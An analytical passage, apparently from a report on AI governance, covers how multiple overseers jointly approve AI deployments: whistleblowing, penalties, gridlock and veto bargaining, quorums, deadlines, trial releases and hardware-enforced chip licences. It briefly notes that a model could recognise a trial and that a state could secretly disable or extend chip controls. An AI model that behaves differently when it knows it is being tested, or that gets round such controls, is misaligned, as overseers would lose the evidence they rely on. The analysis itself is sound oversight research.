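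Several OpenAI employees have described the consequences of reporting concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher, wrote a memo about weak security and sent it to the board after a serious incident. By his account, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company formally warned him for this and later told him that the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later dropped such agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

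An overseer that relies on confidential sources can also struggle to explain its decisions. Much of the directors' evidence against Altman came from Murati. To protect her, they gave little explanation when they dismissed him, and thezvi thinks this helped turn the staff against them. An overseer needs evidence it can use openly, so it should treat a tip as a reason to request documents, as Toner did, or to run a test.

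In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that this would let safety staff disclose dangerous secrets on their own judgement. His objection has some merit for public disclosure, but hardly any for reports to an overseer already allowed to see the secrets.

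California has since passed a law, SB 53, that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such a channel is useful only if someone acts on the reports. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that staff had warned by email about poor monitoring of OpenAI's newest models during testing. Sending such warnings to every overseer at once would make them harder to ignore.

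### Penalties

A penalty deters a hidden plan only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than the expected gain. If a company expects to gain $100 million from a plan and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $1 billion. Boeing's criminal penalty was about a quarter of that, though compensation and the grounding of its aircraft cost it far more.

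A penalty can also be too drastic to enforce. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave and he returned within days. The directors might have done better with a smaller sanction after the first false report, such as requiring the safety board to confirm every future approval to them in writing.

Forkner's acquittal suggests that overseers should not rely on proving what somebody knew. They can avoid needing such proof by making approvals lapse automatically, like the conditional approvals described earlier, whenever there is an unauthorised difference between the running system's fingerprint and the approved one. A developer that made an honest mistake should be able to restore the approved version straight away and carry on.

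## Gridlock and the ways out of it

If every important change to a system needs a new approval, the process has more chances to stall. Gridlock occurs when the overseers approve no version of a deployment even though, on the pooled evidence, at least one version would be acceptable to all of them. If no such version exists, refusal is the right result.

In the worked example, three strict overseers are right to refuse a general release after two passes and a fail. But they are in gridlock if they also refuse a restricted release, with safeguards they trust, that would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. They are also in gridlock if a system passed all three tests and they refuse it because they never compared results. Outsiders can rarely tell gridlock from a justified refusal, because they haven't seen the pooled evidence.

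### Why acceptable deployments fail

Some gridlock arises simply because each additional overseer is another chance for a wrongful refusal. Suppose each overseer has a 10% chance of refusing an acceptable system, perhaps because of a false alarm or a missing document. If these mistakes are independent and approval must be unanimous, n overseers approve the system with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three overseers and 35% for ten. For ten overseers to do as well as three, each would have to cut their wrongful refusals to about 3%. Mistakes do less damage when they share a cause. If one confusing document leads all the overseers to refuse together, and there are no other wrongful refusals, the system is approved 90% of the time however many overseers there are.

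Bargaining is another cause of gridlock. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, their values are independent, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless somebody subsidises the trade or forces one of them to take part. The buyer gains by understating the item's worth and the seller by overstating it, so some worthwhile trades fall through. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, a trade would be worthwhile half the time. Under the best possible procedure, the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher, which happens 28% of the time.

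George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a shared project needs everyone's consent, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the number of people grows, even if the project is almost certainly worth its cost.

For example, suppose a developer can spend an average of $1.8 million per overseer on safeguards. Each overseer needs either $1 million or $2 million worth, with equal probability, and only that overseer knows which. The average need is $1.5 million, so the budget for a large panel is almost certainly sufficient. But an overseer that needs $1 million would still prefer $2 million, and the developer can't afford to give everyone that much. It can discourage exaggeration only if a high claim puts the whole deployment at risk. One high claim changes that risk substantially on a panel of three but hardly at all on a panel of a hundred, so on the larger panel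 nearly every overseer that needs $1 million will claim to need $2 million.

| Overseers | Chance that the budget covers everyone's real needs | Highest chance of agreement under any procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 78% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 6% |

Some of the theorems' assumptions fit joint authorisation well, since every overseer with a veto can refuse a deal and usually no outsider makes up a shortfall. However, the theorems concern private tastes that nobody can check. Much of what overseers know is instead evidence about the same system, which they can often show one another. An honest evaluator also has no use for safeguards it doesn't need, and real panels are small. The theorems are therefore probably a better guide to governments or business partners that want something from the deal than to evaluators who only want to know whether a system is safe.

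### Vetoes as bargaining chips

An overseer can also use its veto to demand things that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a release is worth $9 million to the developer, and each of three overseers would be satisfied with its own set of safeguards costing $1 million. If each holds out for concessions worth $4 million, the total is $12 million and the developer abandons the release, although $3 million would have been enough to satisfy all three.

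Veto players are the people or institutions that must agree before a policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy tends to become harder to change as their number rises and their aims move further apart. Suppose a system has 40,000 users. The board committee prefers 80,000, the evaluator 60,000 and the government institute 50,000, and each accepts any change that brings the number closer to its own preference. All three would then accept an increase to anything below 60,000. Adding a fourth overseer that prefers 70,000 would not change this range, because the institute is already more restrictive, but adding one that prefers 30,000 would block every increase.

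That last case isn't gridlock as defined here, since no change would suit everyone. Better procedures can't resolve a real disagreement, but they can help overseers discover it sooner.

One remedy for hold-outs is to make each overseer give written reasons for a veto and to accept only reasons related to risk. This has a cost too. A determined overseer can present almost any demand as a safety concern, while an honest one may have a well-founded suspicion that it can't yet document. (Approvals that wait for each other are another cause of gridlock, but a clear rule for counting them solves that.)

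### Finding a mix that everyone accepts

Sometimes an acceptable version exists but nobody has proposed it. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, by Choo, Goldberg and Teh, gives an algorithm for finding one when overseers answer only yes or no. The developer has a fixed set of options and can mix them, for instance by sending 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more reliable one. Each overseer privately scores every option from 0 to 1 and accepts a mix if the average score, weighted by each option's share, reaches that overseer's minimum.

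The paper's example has three stakeholders and three options. Here the three overseers take the stakeholders' places.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Evaluator | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Government institute | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No option on its own is acceptable to all three overseers. But a mix of 25% A, 60% B and 15% C scores 0.64 with the committee, 0.725 with the evaluator and 0.32 with the institute, so all three accept it.

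A clerk who knows none of these scores can still find an acceptable mix. The algorithm always proposes as much of option A as the limits learned so far allow, then as much of B. In this example, it runs as follows:

1. The clerk proposes A alone. The committee accepts and the evaluator refuses.
2. The clerk asks the evaluator about mixes of two options at a time. Between an option it accepts and one it refuses, there is a single point where its answer changes, and the clerk finds that point by repeatedly narrowing the range. Two such points are enough to work out every mix of the three options that the evaluator would accept.
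3. The clerk proposes the largest share of A that the evaluator accepts, which is 37.5% A and 62.5% B. The committee accepts and the institute refuses.
4. The clerk learns the institute's limit in the same way. It turns out to require at least 12.5% C.
5. The clerk proposes about 29.7% A, 57.8% B and 12.5% C. The committee accepts, and the search is over.

The clerk never had to learn the committee's limit, so the method took fewer questions. If the limits learned so far rule out every mix, the clerk has proved that no acceptable mix exists. The clerk can also name a group of overseers, no larger than the number of options, whose demands conflict. For example, one overseer might insist on at least 60% of one option while another insists on at least 60% of a second. Further negotiation over the same options can't then produce an agreement, so the developer has to change them, perhaps by adding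 a safeguard.

The table shows how the number of questions grows. Here n is the number of stakeholders, m is the number of options and ε is the smallest step between scores (0.1 in the example). O(…) means the number grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets, and Ω(…) means it grows at least in proportion.

| Method | Questions |
|---|---|
| Learn every stakeholder's limit | O(nm log(1/ε)) |
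| Learn a limit only after a refusal | O(n² + nm log(1/ε)) |
| Sample stakeholders at random (average number) | O(nm log n + min{n, m³ log n} × m log(1/ε)) |
| Least that any method needs in the worst case | Ω((n − min{n, m}) + (min{n, m} − 1) log(1/ε)) |

Even a single stakeholder may have to answer a number of questions proportional to m. Random sampling helps when there are many stakeholders and few options, so it doesn't help with three overseers. A good guess about who will object does help. If the clerk has to learn only R limits, the bound falls to O((n + m log(1/ε))R), and a bad guess doesn't make the worst case worse than before.

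Every question is a proposal that somebody has to evaluate, and evaluating an AI system could take weeks. The algorithm also relies on consistent and honest answers. But an overseer might refuse an acceptable mix hoping for a better one, and Choo and colleagues deliberately do not consider such tactics.

### Can overseers average a catastrophe?

Averaging makes sense for harms that grow in proportion to use. If option A sometimes gives bad legal advice, sending it a quarter of the requests will cause about a quarter of the harm that sending it all of them would. Averaging makes much less sense for catastrophes. Suppose A will help someone build a weapon and the other options will not. If each request has a 25% chance of going to A, an attacker who asks ten times has a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. The developer could instead draw lots once and give everybody the same option, but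 there would then be a 25% chance of exposing the public to the full danger of A.

An overseer can still rule out A within the model by scoring it 0, scoring the other options 1 and setting its minimum at 1. It is harder to express that a catastrophe is a million times worse than an ordinary failure, because this requires scores in steps of a millionth. The log(1/ε) part of the bound becomes only six times as large as in the example, but few people could say whether they would accept a 0.0002% share of A and refuse 0.0003%. Overseers should probably agree first on which options to rule out, then use the algorithm to mix the rest.

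### Asking again after a refusal

A developer can also respond to a refusal with a different proposal. But an overseer who expects this may refuse an acceptable proposal and wait for a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who can keep making offers to a veto holder without knowing what the veto holder wants.

Suppose a developer wants to release a system to all its customers. The overseer would ideally like it released to either 40% or 70% of them, and the developer doesn't know which. The overseer compares each offer with no release, so the cautious type (40%) accepts anything up to 80%, and the permissive type (70%) would accept even 100%. But if the developer asks for 100% and is likely to fall back to 80% after a refusal, the permissive type will refuse and wait. The developer might as well ask for 80%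 at the start.

Ali and colleagues show that the developer can sometimes do better by starting low, which they call leapfrogging. It first offers just under 40%. The cautious type accepts, but the permissive type refuses because it expects an offer of 100% next and very slightly prefers that, even after the delay. After a refusal, the developer knows it is dealing with the permissive type and has no reason to ask for less than 100%. If delay does little harm, leapfrogging is better than asking for 80% when the permissive type is more than two-thirds likely.

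In their general model, Ali and colleagues find conditions under which the proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit to all its offers in advance. The same game can also have an equilibrium in which the proposer quickly gives way and the overseer gets roughly what it wants, so the result may depend on which pattern of bargaining the two sides expect. The analysis extends to a committee that decides by majority, as long as the proposer learns only whether each offer passed, not who voted for it.

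These tactics make sense when both sides know the facts and disagree about how wide a release should be. But an AI overseer that refuses a narrow release may have found something dangerous, and a developer would be badly mistaken to respond by asking for more. The simplest remedy is for overseers to say, with each refusal, what they would have accepted. This saves time, but the developer will then ask for exactly that much.

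### Majorities, quorums and a higher authority

A k-of-n rule with k below n stops one overseer from blocking a deployment alone. If each overseer independently refuses 10% of acceptable systems by mistake, a two-out-of-three rule approves 97% of those systems, compared with 73% if all three must agree. With ten overseers, an eight-out-of-ten rule approves 93%, compared with 35% under unanimity. However, an outvoted overseer may be the one that found a real danger.

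Overseers can also fail to reach a decision because one of them is absent. If each overseer is available on 95% of days, a group of three is fully available on 86% of days and a group of ten on 60%. A quorum rule sets how many must take part for a decision to count. If only those present vote, an applicant can wait until a strict overseer is away. If an absence counts as a refusal, an overseer can block a deployment without giving a reason by not attending. Naming deputies in advance avoids both problems, but each deputy needs the same evidence and security clearance as the overseer they replace.

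Escalation passes a deadlocked decision to somebody else, such as a minister, a court or a larger panel. The higher authority usually knows less about the system than the overseers do, and may be under more political pressure. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for approving individual actions by AI agents, in which a group of evaluators can approve, reject or escalate. Both authors work at OpenKedge, whose software they build on.

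Appealing to a higher authority can also discourage compromise. Suppose the institute would allow 10,000 users, the developer wants 90,000, and the authority usually splits the difference, at 50,000. If the institute moves to 30,000 beforehand, the midpoint rises to 60,000, so the institute has a reason not to move. Major League Baseball deals with this in salary disputes by making arbitrators choose one side's final offer, which rewards the more reasonable side. For a dangerous AI system, though, both final offers might be bad, so the authority should be free to reject both.

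### Deadlines and silence

A deadline prevents endless delay, but there must be a rule for what happens if an overseer misses it. Suppose a moderate institute is the only overseer and has time to test 750 of the 1,000 applications in the worked example. It approves the 375 that pass, including 75 dangerous systems. If silence counts as refusal, the 250 untested applications are refused, including 125 for safe systems. If silence counts as consent, 125 more dangerous systems go into use, for a total of 200. Treating silence as consent also means that the institute can block a system only by objecting in time, which gives the applicant a reason to apply when the institute is busy.

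Deadlines can affect reviewers even when a missed deadline doesn't lead to automatic approval. US drug companies help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency works to tight deadlines. At the time of the study described below, it promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

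Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more problems after approval. Since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and 14% of them later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others, according to the trade publication MM+M. The problems after approval included market withdrawals and label changes, according to Harvard News Office (2008).

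The FDA then found mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted them in a letter to the journal but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a 15% chance of severe safety problems.

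The correction changed that figure very little, but the percentages in the original data correspond to only about 14 drugs approved near the deadline and six or seven others. Reviewers may also leave the hardest cases until last, and those drugs might have caused more problems even without a deadline. The study therefore suggests, but does not prove, that deadlines make reviews worse.

Carpenter and his colleagues suggested more staff and less rigid deadlines. For AI systems, it would also help to start the clock only when the developer has supplied all the evidence, and to stop it while the overseers wait for answers, as the European Commission can in its merger reviews. An overseer could still avoid deciding by repeatedly asking for documents, so someone else should be able to rule that the file is complete.

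### Release on trial

Overseers who disagree about a full release may still agree to a small, temporary one. After two passes and a fail, for example, strict overseers might allow a month's trial with a few hundred vetted users. If such a trial would expose a dangerous system three times out of four, a month without any sign of danger lowers the probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to 5.9%, and they can approve a wider release. A trial is much less informative if the model can recognise it, or if the danger would appear only among users whom the vetting excludes.

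The rule for ending the trial matters as much as the rule for starting it. If all three overseers must agree to withdraw the system, any one of them can keep a dangerous product in use, and gridlock now favours the developer. If approval instead expires unless all three renew it, the system stops when they can't agree. But users who depend on the system will object, and overseers may renew an approval they would not have given initially.

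### Rules that AI chips enforce

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using expiring approvals to enforce agreements between states. It suggests sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The second processor could, for example, block very large training runs that lack a licence. Depending on the design, a valid licence might need a signature from any one of several governments, a majority or all of them.

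Licences would lapse unless the governments renewed them, because a chip's owner could block an order to stop. Engineers have yet to solve several technical problems, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may be less secure.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic design in which a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. If the signatories can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

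The alternative is a k-of-n rule, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes as a way to prevent a single party from imposing excessive restrictions. Several parties could still do so together. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group of states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or pressure a leading state to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a change. That takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, three opponents still leave seven supporters, so blocking it takes four.

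A veto over a release favours caution, but a veto over new restrictions lets the state most willing to take risks keep them out.

Expiry dates also create dangers. If every chip shuts down when the rules lapse, a state can demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly disabled the restrictions on its own chips could even refuse to sign, shutting down only the other states' chips. Letting the signatories extend the old rules reduces this danger, but if one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres. If an extension needs a majority of three states, two of them can together demand concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that a state can't secretly sign two conflicting versions, though the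 details need more research.

A baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permissions that chips fall back on when the current rules expire, would soften the effect of a deadlock. It might allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, and let larger groups run models that the authorities have already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take these uses away. For the same reason, nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the ruleset or withdraw permission for a model that later turned out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie also expect the ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions.

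Aarne and Petrie argue that, with such a baseline in place, a veto for every major state might even be desirable. AI development could affect all of humanity and possibly threaten its existence, so it may be right to require the consent of all the main parties. The veto could apply to chips used for research, while chips that run existing models kept operating under the baseline. Hospitals and businesses would then keep their AI systems during a dispute, and only the development of new ones would stop.

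The main objection to a universal veto is that it can preserve the status quo even when the status quo is bad. If the old rules stay in force until every state agrees, a state that benefits from a loophole can keep it open. If research stops until every state agrees, a state that is behind can hold back the leaders for as long as it likes, and Aarne and Petrie themselves expect major states to find an indefinite ban on advanced research unacceptable. The case for the veto is strongest if continuing without agreement would be more dangerous than stopping, but states are likely to disagree about whether it would be.

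Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which the rules start very strict and can only become looser. This might suit the period after a serious accident, when everybody accepts that the danger is real but its size is still unknown. Chip owners would not have to fear new restrictions, so they would have less reason to resist the first set. But the states could not tighten the rules if they discovered a new danger, and a limit on computing power would protect them less each year as developers learned to do more with the same chips.
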